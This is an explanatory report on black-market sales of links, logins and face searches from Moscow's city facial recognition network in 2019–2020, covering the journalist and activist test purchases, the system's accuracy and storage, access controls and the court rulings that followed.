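# Black-market access to Moscow's facial recognition system, 2019–2020

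## How did Moscow's facial recognition system work, and who was allowed to search it?

Moscow's city government runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. In 2017 it began to connect some of them to facial recognition software, and by early 2020 the software covered more than 105,000 cameras. Only officials were supposed to have access. But in December 2019 Andrey Kaganskikh, a journalist at MBKh Media, reported that he had paid anonymous sellers to search the network for his own face. The Kremlin opponent Mikhail Khodorkovsky founded MBKh Media. Anna Kuznetsova, a paralegal and activist who volunteered for the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, made a similar purchase in 2020. The sellers belonged to a trade that Russians call *probiv*, in which someone looks up a stranger's personal data for a fee, often through an insider with access to an official or company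 database. The Moscow Times' *For Sale* (2019) reported that live feeds from the city's cameras were also on sale.

### From the camera to the police

Moscow's Department of Information Technologies (DIT) operates the network, which has cameras in courtyards, at the entrances of apartment blocks, in schools and in shops. ICT.Moscow's *City Video Surveillance System*, a description last updated in April 2023 on a city-backed website, lists more than 164,000 cameras under government contracts for "video surveillance as a service", in which the city pays contractors for the pictures instead of buying the equipment. About 49,000 more belong to outside systems in parks, transport facilities, banks and shopping centres, which also feed the city's network.

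The footage goes to the Unified Data Storage and Processing Center (ECHD, from its Russian initials; some English reports write YTKD), through which officials watch live and recorded video. In 2017 the center kept recordings for five days and held about 20 million hours of video at a time, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow upgrading CCTV cameras with facial recognition capabilities*. That is about what 170,000 cameras produce in five days of continuous recording. Artem Ermolaev, then head of DIT, said facial recognition was added because police officers could not get through so much video on their own.

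ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System* outlines how the system matches faces. A program called a detector finds the faces in each frame. Recognition algorithms turn each face into a digital code, a list of numbers that describes its features. The software then compares this code with codes made from reference photos, which the police supply for wanted people. When two codes are close enough, the system alerts the police, and an officer has to decide whether the two pictures show the same person. When the city launched the system at scale in January 2020, a representative of NtechLab, the best known of the software suppliers, stressed that only law enforcement officials made the final identification, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest*.

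Police also have a search program, PARSIV, that is linked to the central store. Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system* summarises a report describing the program by the anonymous research group RKS Global. The Moscow metro has its own recognition system, Sfera, so an arrest in a metro station does not necessarily involve the DIT network.

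### Live alerts and searches of past images

The same comparison of codes serves two purposes, and the first is live alerts. The police compile a watchlist of photos of wanted people, and the software checks every new face on camera against it. Alexey Minin, then NtechLab's chief executive, said in Biometric Update's *From big data to video biometrics, NtechLab CEO on safe cities* that the company promised alerts within half a second at the gates of large events, because a second later the guards would have lost the person in the crowd.

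In August 2018 a policeman stopped Mikhail Aksel, an activist in the opposition party The Other Russia, at the Sportivnaya metro station and told him that the station's security systems had identified him as a wanted criminal. The screen in the station's police office showed his name, date of birth and address in red, with a warning. According to *Russia Is Building One of the World's Largest Facial Recognition Networks* (Light, 2019), the profile listed no case number, investigating officer or charges, only a note that an officer of the Interior Ministry's Center for Combating Extremism had added him. The police let him go after a phone call. The software had identified Aksel correctly, and the problem was his entry on the watchlist, which more accurate recognition would not have fixed.

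In a face search, the user submits one photo, and the software looks for similar faces among images that the cameras have already captured. It returns stills, each with the camera, address, date and time. The person in the photo does not have to be on any list or under suspicion. Kaganskikh and Kuznetsova bought this service. It would attract customers because so many front doors have cameras that a few days of results can be enough to suggest where someone lives and when they come home.

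Minin thought public worry about facial recognition was "overheated", arguing that nobody can find a person in camera data without first indexing a wide database of citizens. That is a fair point about a police officer who has an unknown face and wants a name. But a stalker or debt collector already has the person's name and photo, and needs only the photo to search for where that person has been.

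### What a similarity score measures

Both kinds of comparison produce a similarity score, a number for how alike two faces are, and the operator treats scores above some threshold as matches. According to ICT.Moscow, the analytics only measure how far the camera image matches the reference image and do not identify a citizen. A score of 80 per cent therefore does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. A false match occurs when the software presents someone else as the person sought.

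The more faces a search covers, the more false matches it usually returns. Suppose the software wrongly scores a stranger above the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of a million stored faces will then return about ten strangers. If the person sought passed the cameras five times and the software caught all five, ten of the fifteen stills will show somebody else, even though all fifteen have high scores. A search of ten million faces would return about a hundred strangers along with the same five correct stills. These error rates are invented for the example; the real ones depend on the software, the threshold and the pictures.

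Minin said that small differences between algorithms grow quickly once a system holds millions or billions of images, and that low-quality pictures make the problem worse. NtechLab's software could work with faces only 50 to 60 pixels across, which suited cheap street cameras. A police officer who receives a live alert can stop the person and ask for documents, but someone who buys a face search has only the stills and may be unable to tell a good match from a bad one if they don't know the person.

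### How many cameras had recognition

More than 3,000 Moscow cameras had live facial recognition in September 2017, according to the European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which concerned a demonstrator whom police traced after a protest in the metro. The project stayed small for the next two years. In April 2019 Eduard Lysenko, the city's minister for information technologies, said that only 1,500 cameras had recognition and that the city planned to reach 105,000 by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow's CCTV network to deploy facial recognition to 70 times more cameras*. It is unclear why his figure is lower than the one for 2017. The city may have taken cameras out of the trial, or the two counts may cover different things.

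The large expansion followed quickly. The city announced a tender for the software in May 2019, and Mayor Sergei Sobyanin declared the system launched as of 1 January 2020. By March, The Moscow Times (2020) was reporting more than 105,000 cameras with facial recognition. The whole network had about 170,000 cameras in both 2017 and December 2019, so the city had mostly added software to an existing network.

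Published totals differ mainly because some reports count every camera in the network and others count only those connected to recognition. Biometric Update's article on the 2020 launch gives the size of "the system" as up to 175,000 cameras, which a reader could mistake for the number with recognition. Some totals also include planned cameras. In the spring of 2019 Sobyanin spoke of expanding the network to 200,000 cameras, while the official plan for that year was almost 175,000, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

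Some sources do contradict each other on how many cameras had recognition. The European Court of Human Rights states that all of Moscow's cameras, about 175,000 at the time, had live recognition by 1 September 2020. ICT.Moscow, two and a half years later, still gives 105,000 out of 213,000. *Surveillance of the population*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), gives a lower share, one third of some 230,000 cameras, or about 77,000. The city's own figure of 105,000 is probably the best, because its departments connect the cameras and, since they present recognition as a success, have little reason to understate its reach. A reasonable estimate for the period of the two purchases is therefore a network of 170,000 to 175,000 cameras, with recognition on some 105,000 of them from early 2020 and on an uncertain but growing number in late 2019.

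### Who had official access

Officially, federal bodies, the mayor's officials, law enforcement agencies and other executive authorities had access. Shortly before facial recognition launched citywide, EWDN's *In Moscow, 200,000 cameras with advanced facial recognition software track 12.6 million* put the number of government employees, intelligence officers and police who could open the footage at 16,000. ICT.Moscow later gave a figure of more than 15,700 employees of municipal departments and law enforcement agencies. For the metro, a 2017 federal decree gave the Federal Security Service, the police and the federal transport inspectorate access.

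Many of these people had no role in criminal investigations. City staff used the cameras to check whether contractors had cleaned the yards and collected the rubbish, to follow construction work, and to look for illegal advertising. These tasks require viewing a camera's picture but not searching for a face. ICT.Moscow does not report how many of the 15,700 could run a face search, and the number may well have been much smaller. Almost any account holder could in principle have leaked a live feed, but selling face searches also required someone with access to the recognition function.

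### NtechLab and the other suppliers

News reports on the leaks often used a single name for the system, NtechLab, which is a company founded in 2015. It became known in 2016 for FindFace, an app that compared a phone photo of a stranger with some 200 million profiles on VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. The company then withdrew the app from the public and turned to security and retail customers. At the 2018 football World Cup in Russia, its software checked visitors' faces against databases of criminals and other persons of interest, according to *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024).

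DIT managed Moscow's surveillance programme, and NtechLab was one of its suppliers. NtechLab's software detects faces, compares them with a database and notifies the police. The contract documents with DIT gave an initial price of 200 million rubles, about $3.1 million, while a state purchase database showed 3.3 billion rubles for the system's hardware, more than sixteen times as much. Some reports wrongly describe the cameras as NtechLab's, but Minin said the company made no money on hardware. Sergey Chemezov, the head of the state defence group Rostec, which had a stake in NtechLab, added to the confusion in 2023 when he told President Putin that "every camera has this NtechLab facial recognition system".

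In 2022 the BBC Russian Service reviewed four maintenance contracts published by Elektronnaya Moskva, a company under the mayor's office, and found that the system used recognition algorithms from four developers: NtechLab, Tevian, VisionLabs and Synesis, which makes a product called Kipod. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* adds that the system started with three algorithms and that Kipod came later. According to DIT, all four algorithms processed every video stream at the same time, and a formula combined their results.

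DIT's explanation dates from 2022 and concerns video streams. If face searches worked in the same way, no single company's software produced the matches, but the explanation doesn't establish how a search ran in 2019 or 2020. In January 2020 a DIT representative said the city had already bought temporary licences from companies including VisionLabs and Tevian. Kaganskikh made his purchase before the January launch, when the mix of software may have been different again. NtechLab's part in the Moscow system is well documented, but linking a particular purchased search to its algorithm would require evidence from the search itself, such as a log or a recognisable interface.

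### The network in 2026

The system is still in use. In November 2026 Sobyanin said that police had used facial recognition to detain more than 18,600 people on the federal wanted list since 2021, according to Moskva News Agency's *Собянин представил Путину ИИ-сервисы, помогающие управлять мегаполисом*. The network has grown considerably since October 2022, when the mayor's office counted 213,000 cameras, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow government plans to spend over €374m on video surveillance* (2022).

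Recent figures for the size of the camera network differ. In August 2026, Dmitry Sablin, a member of the State Duma, said in Moskva News Agency's *Более 120 новых камер видеонаблюдения будет установлено в Филимонковском районе* that there were more than 325,000 cameras, including over 112,000 at building entrances. Later that month, Anton Frolov, an executive at the company RVi Group, told Крачун (2026), in *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями*, that there were more than 287,000. Neither man works for DIT, and neither said how many of the cameras have facial recognition.

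## What did the people who bought access receive?

Kaganskikh found that customers could pay to watch one camera, to watch every camera in the city, or to learn where the cameras had recorded a particular face. MBKh Media published his investigation in early December 2019. The fullest English account is *As Moscow’s facial recognition system activates, journalists find access to it*, a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

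### What was on sale

The cheapest product was a link to a single camera, which opened the live picture and footage from the previous five days. Meduza put the price at several thousand rubles and The Moscow Times at tens of dollars, which is consistent with the exchange rate of the time, about 64 rubles to the dollar. The ECHD, the city's central store for footage, generated these links automatically, and Kaganskikh reported that people had been able to copy them since at least 2016. According to a BleepingComputer article circulated on the Nexa mailing list in Turin, a link stopped working after five days. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020) cites Roskomsvoboda's finding that police officers received facial recognition data through links that they could easily share.

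For 30,000 rubles (about $470) or more, a buyer could get an official's username and password, which gave access to every camera in the network. TechNadu, a technology news site, reported that sellers were still advertising this kind of access in July 2020, again with five days of recordings. They described the access as long-lasting because the password rarely changed. None of these reports mentions whether a purchased login also allowed face searches, which many officials may not have been able to run.

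The third product was the face search. Most sellers offered a month of results, compared with the five days of video that came with a link. A face search can also reveal which building to watch, which someone using a link needs to know already. BleepingComputer named private detectives, scammers and people who sell surveillance services as typical customers for black-market access.

Kaganskikh said the sellers were police officers and bureaucrats who could log in to the ECHD. The trade in logins partly supports his claim, because each login belonged to an official with access. But the official may have sold it to a middleman, or someone may have stolen it, so the seller a buyer dealt with did not necessarily work for the state.

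The reports describe the links and logins only as offers. The face search is the only product that Kaganskikh is known to have tested. TechNadu's statement that the investigators bought access to a network of 3,000 facial recognition cameras is misleading, because they received the results of one search.

### Kaganskikh's search

Kaganskikh sent a seller a photo of himself, so he could judge every result and was not paying anyone to track another person. Meduza notes that he did not disclose the price.

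The file Kaganskikh got back contained 238 stills from 140 cameras, and he was in none of them. Many of the people appeared to be women. He said that privacy law prevented him from showing the pictures, but that the system had matched him with people who really did resemble him, with the same wrinkles or nose shape.

The search results also included a figure of 67 per cent. BleepingComputer calls it a similarity, which would mean that the software rated these strangers' faces as 67 per cent like Kaganskikh's. That makes more sense than Meduza's description of it as an accuracy rating, because if 67 per cent of the matches had been accurate, about 160 of the stills would have shown him.

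A court ruling from the previous month also suggests this. Kalashnikova (2022), in *К вопросу о защите права на неприкосновенность частной жизни*, a student conference paper on Russian and British privacy rulings, reports that a Moscow district court held that the city's system analyses how alike two images are "with a certain degree of probability (65%)", and that this is not identification. If 65 per cent was the threshold for a match, Kaganskikh's lookalikes had only just passed it, but the court may have meant something else by the number.

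Each still also had a label, which Meduza translates as "self" or "other". "Self" meant the person often passed that camera and so probably lived there, while "other" meant the person had never appeared on it before. It is unclear which label the software gave someone who had come by two or three times. Semivolos (2023) reports in *The Advent of Facial Recognition* that Damir Gainutdinov, a lawyer at the human rights group Agora, has also said that cameras at entrance doors can recognise whether a passer-by lives in the building.

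These labels would be valuable to a stalker, since one correct match marked "self" could reveal a home address. Kaganskikh received the locations of up to 238 strangers at particular times and a hint about which of them lived at those locations, but he learned nothing about his own movements.

He blamed the poor result on a shortage of cameras with facial recognition. Only about 3,000 had it, less than 2 per cent of the network, and he said that with more of them the system might have caught him in front of his own apartment building. The shortage could well explain why he was missing, although the software may also have failed to recognise him when he did pass a camera. It does not explain the 238 strangers, because the file should have been empty if he had not passed any of the cameras. The software must have had a low threshold for a match, or else it returned the most similar faces, however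 poor the resemblance.

### Was the file genuine?

Kaganskikh was not in any of the pictures, so he had to consider whether the seller had cheated him. He compared the camera codes in the file with the city's public register of cameras, and they all matched. He also said his team had found the cameras at the addresses given, and that their angles matched the stills.

The codes alone prove little, since anyone could have copied them from the register. The angles are better evidence, because the seller needed real pictures from those cameras. But someone with access only to the video could have picked out faces by hand and added the codes and addresses. The main sign that the software had searched for Kaganskikh's face is the resemblance he saw, which is a matter of judgement. Still, the file was probably genuine, because a forger would have had to collect 238 stills from 140 cameras and label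 each one, which is far more work than running a search.

### Kuznetsova's search

Kuznetsova was 20 when she made her purchase for Roskomsvoboda, which was investigating leaks from the system. Bacchi's *Face for Sale* (2020), written for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, gives the most detailed account. Kuznetsova answered one of several advertisements on the messaging app Telegram, paid 16,000 rubles (about $200) and sent a photo of herself. Her lawyer, Ekaterina Abashina, said the purchase took only a couple of messages and the seller did not ask who would use the results or what for. According to ID Tech Wire, an identification technology news site, the service offered a detailed report on the movements of anyone in Moscow.

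Two days later the seller sent her a list of the addresses where cameras had spotted her over the previous month. The seller also sent 79 stills that identified her, along with the times. Some places came up repeatedly, and Abashina said these gave a clear picture of Kuznetsova's home, work and daily habits.

The file contained 79 stills from one month, fewer than three a day, so Sarkis Darbinyan, another lawyer at Roskomsvoboda, exaggerated when he called it "a report of all her movements in Moscow". However, a stalker or burglar would not need a complete record.

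The purchase took place before 16 September 2020, when Kuznetsova filed a lawsuit over it, but the exact date is uncertain. Later accounts differ on where the sale took place and what period the data covered. Human Rights Watch places the sale on the "dark web", a hidden part of the internet, but Abashina, who worked on the case, gives a more specific account of a Telegram advertisement. Semivolos writes that the data covered "a few days", but Bacchi, whose article she cites for the purchase, writes that it covered a month.

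Public knowledge of the file comes from Kuznetsova and her lawyers, who were suing the city at the time and stood to benefit from a striking result. They do not seem to have published a check of the cameras, as Kaganskikh did. But Kuznetsova could recognise herself, and it is hard to see how a seller without access to the system could have produced dozens of street-camera pictures of her from a single photo.

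### What did the 71 per cent measure?

Human Rights Watch says that Kuznetsova obtained data from 79 cameras and that the information about her whereabouts "turned out to be correct in 71 percent of the cases". Bacchi instead reports 79 stills that positively identified her and gives no percentage.

The number 79 more likely refers to stills than to cameras. It could be the count of both only if every camera supplied exactly one still. That would be odd for someone who passed the same places repeatedly, and in Kaganskikh's file 140 cameras had produced 238 stills.

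The 71 per cent could be the share of correct matches. Human Rights Watch's wording suggests that somebody counted the correct results. If 56 of the 79 stills were correct, the share would be 70.9 per cent, and the other 23 would show other people. But this fit is weak evidence, because counts out of 79 can round to about four in five of all whole percentages.

The figure could also be a similarity score, like the 67 per cent in Kaganskikh's file. Meduza's "accuracy rating" shows how easily a journalist can mistake such a score for a success rate, and Human Rights Watch may have made the same mistake. In that case all 79 stills could show Kuznetsova, as Bacchi reports, and the accounts would not conflict. This explanation seems more likely, but confirming it would require the file itself or Roskomsvoboda's notes on it. If it is right, the score helped buyers little, because strangers had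 reached 67 per cent in one search and the right person only 71 per cent in another.

Even if 23 of the pictures were wrong, this would do little to protect Kuznetsova's privacy, because a buyer could probably still have worked out her routine. The 56 correct stills would amount to almost two a day. They would cluster around her home and workplace, while false matches would tend to be scattered across the city.

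### Comparing the two searches

| | Kaganskikh | Kuznetsova |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published December 2019 | Before 16 September 2020 |
| Price of the search | Not disclosed | 16,000 rubles (about $200) |
| Photo submitted | His own | Her own |
| Period covered | Not reported; usually a month | One month |
| Cameras with recognition | About 3,000 | More than 105,000 |
| Results | 238 stills from 140 cameras | 79 stills (or 79 cameras) |
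| Percentage reported | 67, probably a similarity score | 71, meaning uncertain |
| Stills showing the buyer | None | All 79, or about 56 |

The same software could have produced both results. The number of cameras with recognition had grown about 35-fold in less than a year, so Kuznetsova was much more likely to pass one.

The extra cameras cannot be the whole explanation, though. A search through more faces should usually return more false matches, but Kuznetsova received at most about 23, compared with 238 for Kaganskikh. The city may have raised the threshold for a match or switched to better software, the system may have limited the number of results, or the seller may have removed the poor matches before sending the file. Kuznetsova's photo may also have been clearer, or her face less like other people's.

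The two searches also cannot show how accurate the system was. Accuracy here means both how many of the returned stills show the right person and how many of that person's appearances on camera the software finds. Measuring the second requires knowing how often Kaganskikh and Kuznetsova passed a camera with facial recognition, which nobody recorded. Suppose all 79 stills showed Kuznetsova. The software would then have found her 79 per cent of the time if she passed such cameras 100 times that month, but about 8 per cent of the time if she passed them 1,000 times.

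The share of correct stills from one person is also a poor guide to the software's accuracy. Kuznetsova's pictures all depended on the same photo and the same face, and many probably came from the same few doorways, so they are not equivalent to 79 separate tests, or anywhere near that many. Kaganskikh's share of zero may reflect where he had walked more than how well the software worked. A proper test would need many volunteers of different ages and appearances who recorded each time they passed a camera.

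### Other cases in 2020

Human Rights Watch reports that by the time of Kuznetsova's lawsuit, Roskomsvoboda had documented at least seven cases that year in which someone offered a Moscow resident's personal data for sale online. It refers to them as leaks from the facial recognition system. It is unclear whether Kuznetsova's case is one of the seven. Human Rights Watch does not describe the other cases, so they cannot show whether her result was typical.

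The count is a minimum, and the real number could be far higher, because people are not notified when someone else searches for their face, and neither the buyer nor the seller has any reason to tell them. Roskomsvoboda's campaign page, *Campaign against facial recognition*, claims that people with access "often" sell it or use it to spy on relatives and friends, but it gives no examples or figures. Seven cases are too few to establish how common this was, but Kuznetsova could choose from several Telegram advertisements, which suggests that sellers expected regular customers.

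## What did the purchases reveal about data protection and oversight?

The purchases are mainly evidence of how poorly the city controlled people who already had access to the camera network. Kaganskikh said the sellers worked for the state, and two police officers later pleaded guilty in the criminal case over Kuznetsova's data. There is no sign that anyone hacked the network to supply either of them.

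### Links, logins and searches

The formal controls were reasonable. DIT said that police officers could open the system only from their workplaces and only for official duties, according to *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a report by the Russian human rights media project OVD-Info. Each user had a personal account and signed a promise not to share the login or password.

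The shareable links made those accounts much less useful as a safeguard. Requiring a login each time someone opened a link would have been safer. Kaganskikh and Roskomsvoboda both reported the weakness, so it is well supported, but only Kaganskikh dated it to 2016 or earlier. If he was right, the weakness had lasted about three years by the time he published.

The evidence on logins is weaker because no journalist or researcher appears to have tested one. If they worked as advertised, the workplace rule had little or no technical enforcement, since a password would have been almost useless to a private detective if the system had refused connections from outside government offices. Logins were still being advertised in July 2020, which suggests that the city had not fixed the problem, although those advertisements could have been fraudulent.

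The face searches are the best evidence, because two buyers received results. According to a Moscow City Court ruling quoted by OVD-Info, police used the ECHD's video analytics to find people who were on the federal wanted list, banned by a court from mass events, or under administrative supervision. Nothing suggests that Kaganskikh or Kuznetsova belonged to any of these groups, yet someone submitted their photos and got results. Either the software let users search without giving a reason, or it let them give a false one.

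An officer probably did not need a judge's permission either. Darbinyan, the Roskomsvoboda lawyer, told Bacchi that the regulations did not clearly define how and when police could use the cameras. Court rulings mention footage requests from neighbourhood officers, criminal investigators and the anti-extremism police. OVD-Info could not establish whether the rules excluded any police unit.

### How could a seller deliver a month of sightings?

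According to OVD-Info, DIT's website listed a storage limit of five days for video from entrances and courtyards and thirty days for video from crowded places. A 2015 regulation allowed reserved footage to be kept for another thirty days. In court, Roskomsvoboda's lawyers cited a limit of two to five days and pointed out that Kuznetsova had received data covering a longer period, as Human Rights Watch's *Russia* reported in 2021. The longer period looks like a breach, but there are other possible explanations.

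Kuznetsova's older sightings may have come from the cameras in crowded places, which keep footage for thirty days. The BleepingComputer article on the Nexa list reports that just over 4,000 of the 175,000 cameras, or about 2 per cent, are in such places, but someone who often walks through busy squares could still pass several of them a day. If this explanation is right, every still from her doorway would date from the last five days, and all the older ones would come from crowded places. The dates and camera locations in her file would show whether it is, but Roskomsvoboda does not seem to have published them.

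Reserved footage is a less likely source. Residents can call a hotline to have the city keep a particular camera's recording for 30 days, according to ICT.Moscow's *Service for Reserving the Archive from the Cameras*. They made more than 30,000 requests in 2021, so about 2,500 reservations would have been in force at any one time, in a network of some 200,000 cameras. Police could reserve footage too, but before Kuznetsova ordered anything, someone would have had to reserve recordings from the places she visited. The seller also could not have put her photo on a watchlist and waited for alerts, because the file arrived two days after she ordered it and covered the previous month.

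The system may also have stored faces separately from the video. The software can save a small still and the face's digital code, which take up far less space than the recording, and the still can remain searchable after the video is deleted at five days. The "self" and "other" labels in Kaganskikh's file support this explanation, since the software could recognise a regular visitor only from a record of earlier sightings, though a few days of records might have been enough. In August 2021 the city sought an upgrade that would identify people who repeatedly appeared at one location, according to Human Rights Watch. That tool would also need a history of sightings, but the tender came about a year after Kuznetsova's purchase.

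OVD-Info notes that police were still filing reports in November 2021 against people who had protested the previous winter. This is poor evidence that footage was stored for a long time, because officers could have copied it into a case file before the deletion deadline.

The service routinely offered a month of results. Separate storage of face data seems the most natural explanation, but cameras that kept footage for thirty days could also explain it. If the city did store faces separately, DIT may have followed its limits for video, but those limits would not have covered the data that makes a person easiest to follow. Human Rights Watch found that the city's public policies on video data did not regulate the use of facial recognition data.

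### Did anyone check the logs?

OVD-Info reports that, under the rules, the ECHD logged all access to its information, including when someone viewed archived footage or copied it to an external device. A face search should therefore have been recorded, but it is unclear whether the log also included the submitted photo or a reason for the search.

DIT told Bacchi that it monitored the system together with the security forces and informed law enforcement agencies of illegal access. However, the authorities began investigating the two officers only after Kuznetsova's case became public. In December 2019, the state register of court decisions contained no convictions for selling Moscow camera data, according to Meduza's summary of an MBKh Media report.

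One would expect this if nobody reviewed the logs, but reviewers may also have been unable to spot the paid searches, because the system allows officers to search for faces. To find the abuse, a reviewer would have to compare each search with a case file, or at least look for officers who ran unusually many searches. Investigators may have used the logs to trace the two officers afterwards, in which case the logs were useful for prosecution even if they did not prevent the sale.

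DIT also said that reports of illegal access were rare, but few victims would have known there was anything to report. In 2020 Human Rights Watch called on the government to publish verifiable statistics on data breaches. OVD-Info later proposed that the ECHD publish the number of requests from each agency and that independent experts take part in regular audits.

Kirill Koroteyev, a lawyer at Agora, told Human Rights Watch that Russia had no judicial or public oversight of surveillance methods, including facial recognition. In a 2024 report quoted by Biometric Update, the anonymous group RKS Global argued that the lack of explicit regulation and the opacity of the procedures "contribute to the abuse of police access to the database" and to the black market. The report also discusses how police and prosecutors obtain data without going through a court, according to ID Tech's *Secretive group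 details Russia’s biometric surveillance apparatus in new report*.

The two purchases are consistent with RKS Global's argument but cannot prove it, since a corrupt officer may ignore strict rules as well as vague ones. Requiring a court order would have made the sales harder only if the software had blocked searches without one.

### The "only images" argument

Russia's personal data law generally requires written consent to use biometric data, with exceptions for purposes such as the administration of justice and criminal investigations. DIT argued that these rules did not apply to its system. It said it held only images and compared them with photos from the police, without knowing anyone's name. The police then identified the people shown.

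In May 2021 the Moscow City Court accepted this argument in the case of Andrei Petrukhin, whom police had accused of taking part in a protest. According to OVD-Info, the court held that DIT received no names and had neither the technical nor the legal ability to match names to faces.

The argument has some basis in Russian law. In 2013 Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for personal data, explained that photos and video count as biometric data only if the organisation holding them uses them to establish someone's identity. The regulator withdrew this explanation in 2021, but the purpose of the processing still matters, according to *Crucial judgment on biometric personal data* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Denuo. This test makes sense for a shop camera whose recordings nobody searches by face.

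It fits Moscow's system less well. OVD-Info replies that comparing faces leads to identification and that the authorities use it for that purpose. If someone can find a stored face with a photo, that face in practice identifies the person, even if the database contains no names. Kuznetsova's seller needed only a photo of her to search the ECHD, which did not need to contain her identity.

Even if the images were not biometric data, they could be ordinary personal data, which the law defines more broadly as information related to an identifiable person. A record of one woman's movements over a month, collected by searching for her face, seems to fit that definition easily.

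The division of labour between DIT and the police was also less clear than the argument implies. In at least one case, an anti-extremism officer testified that DIT had sent footage of an April 2021 rally with a list of potential protesters. It remained unknown whether DIT or the police had started that search. Police reports often omitted how officers had recognised the accused. A judge at Moscow's Perovsky District Court returned a case because the police had not explained how they knew who was in the video.

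### Alyona Popova's lawsuits

Popova, a lawyer and women's rights activist, challenged the system twice before Kuznetsova did. In 2018 she protested alone outside the State Duma, and a court fined her 20,000 rubles after examining video in which her face was magnified 32 times, according to Belsat's *Russian court refuses to ban facial recognition system in Moscow*. She sued in early October 2019, arguing that the city had processed her biometric data without written consent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

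The defendants replied that she had no proof that anyone had used facial recognition on her. *Russian court rejects facial recognition technology ban* (Sherwin and Barysheva, 2019) reports that a DIT representative told the court that the police had identified her on the spot and that the cameras pointed at public places, not at people. The Savyolovsky District Court dismissed the case on 6 November 2019. According to Human Rights Watch, the court relied largely on DIT's argument and ruled that the data was not personal.

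Popova brought the second case with the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, over a rally in September 2019. They asked the Tverskoy District Court to ban facial recognition at rallies and order stored data deleted, according to Amnesty International's *Intrusive facial recognition technology must not be used to crackdown* (2020). The court ruled against them on 3 March 2020. Koroteyev, who represented Popova, said the ruling showed that "there are no legal defenses for facial recognition complaints", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Facial Recognition Over Privacy Claims* (2020). In July Popova and Milov took their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights.

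Both cases concerned the police's own use of the system, not leaks. But the reasoning in the first also affected people whose data was for sale, because the law's rules on consent, excessive storage and security do not protect camera data if it is not personal data.

### The 2020 law on AI experiments

In April 2020 the Russian parliament adopted a law on experiments with artificial intelligence in Moscow. According to Human Rights Watch, the law let the city test new technology, including facial recognition, free of most restrictions in the personal data law. OVD-Info describes a narrower effect, saying that from July 2020 AI companies on a special register could access personal data with identifying details removed. Removing names would do little to anonymize pictures of faces.

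The law may have weakened the legal case against collecting and storing the large amount of data that the sellers depended on. But the trade began before the law existed, since Kaganskikh had already made his purchase. The law did not legalise the trade either, and DIT told Bacchi later in 2020 that giving outsiders access was a criminal offence.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights issued its first full ruling on Russian facial recognition on 4 July 2023, in the case of Nikolay Glukhin. He had travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after his protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

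Like Popova, Glukhin could not prove directly that police had used facial recognition. The Court accepted that they had, partly because there was no other explanation for how quickly they identified him and the Russian government did not deny it. It also noted that Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology or tell the person concerned. The ECHD's logging rules are consistent with this, because a city database can keep a log that its subjects have no right to see, and Glukhin's case concerned the metro.

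The Court held that facial recognition requires detailed rules and "strong safeguards against the risk of abuse and arbitrariness", and that the need for safeguards is even greater when the recognition is live. It listed minimum safeguards for personal data, including rules on storage, access by third parties, confidentiality and destruction. Russian law did not limit the situations in which police could use the technology or the people they could target. The government also failed to point to any authorisation procedure, supervision or remedy.

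The Court said it had "strong doubts" that the law was adequate, but it did not rule that the law was inadequate. It found a violation of the right to private life because using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society. It also found a violation of freedom of expression.

The judgment does not mention leaks or sales of Moscow's data. It quotes OVD-Info's 2022 report at length but omits the passage on Kuznetsova. Its list of safeguards would cover the failures in her case, but the Court did not examine those failures. The Court did not directly address DIT's argument either, but it described the police as extracting and processing Glukhin's "biometric personal data" from images, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such a system handles only images.

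The ruling had little immediate effect in Russia, which had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. Russia remained legally bound by judgments about earlier events but refused to comply, according to OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023). By the end of 2022, people detained through the metro's recognition system had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, and first-instance courts had rejected the claims in every case the group knew of.

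### The law up to 2026

A law on the Unified Biometric System, a state database of faces and voices, came into force at the end of 2022. It requires institutions that hold such data to transfer it to the state, which then charges for access. It does not specify when a police officer may search street cameras for a face. RKS Global found no public evidence that the authorities had used this database by itself for surveillance, though it suspected the database was part of a larger system. In 2024 RKS Global still found no federal law that explicitly regulated the government's use of facial recognition.

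The meaning of "biometric data" also remained unsettled. According to Denuo, the Ryazan Region Court ruled in March 2026 that a classified-advertising website had not processed such data when it asked a user for a video of himself turning his head. The site wanted to check that a real person controlled the account and had no technical means of identifying users from video. The ruling reinforces the view that purpose matters in deciding whether data are biometric, but it gives DIT limited support because Moscow's system exists to help the police find particular people.

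The government has been trying to combine regional camera systems into a national platform. In January 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development announced a video-processing service planned for that year, according to Biometric Update's *Russia spends 1B on video surveillance purchases*. The ministry expects Russia to have 5 million cameras by 2030, all connected to AI systems that can use facial recognition. If such a platform allowed searches across regions without stronger checks on its users, a corrupt officer could sell records of a person's movements across much of the country.

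## How did the authorities, the courts and NtechLab respond?

The state prosecuted two police officers over the sale of Kuznetsova's data, but it did not pause the system or publish new rules on who could search it. Her lawsuit almost certainly failed. NtechLab does not seem to have commented on the leaks.

### After the 2019 investigation

Meduza's summary of Kaganskikh's report quotes no reply from DIT or the police. The city went ahead with its planned expansion of facial recognition and launched the citywide system within a month, so the investigation did not noticeably delay the expansion.

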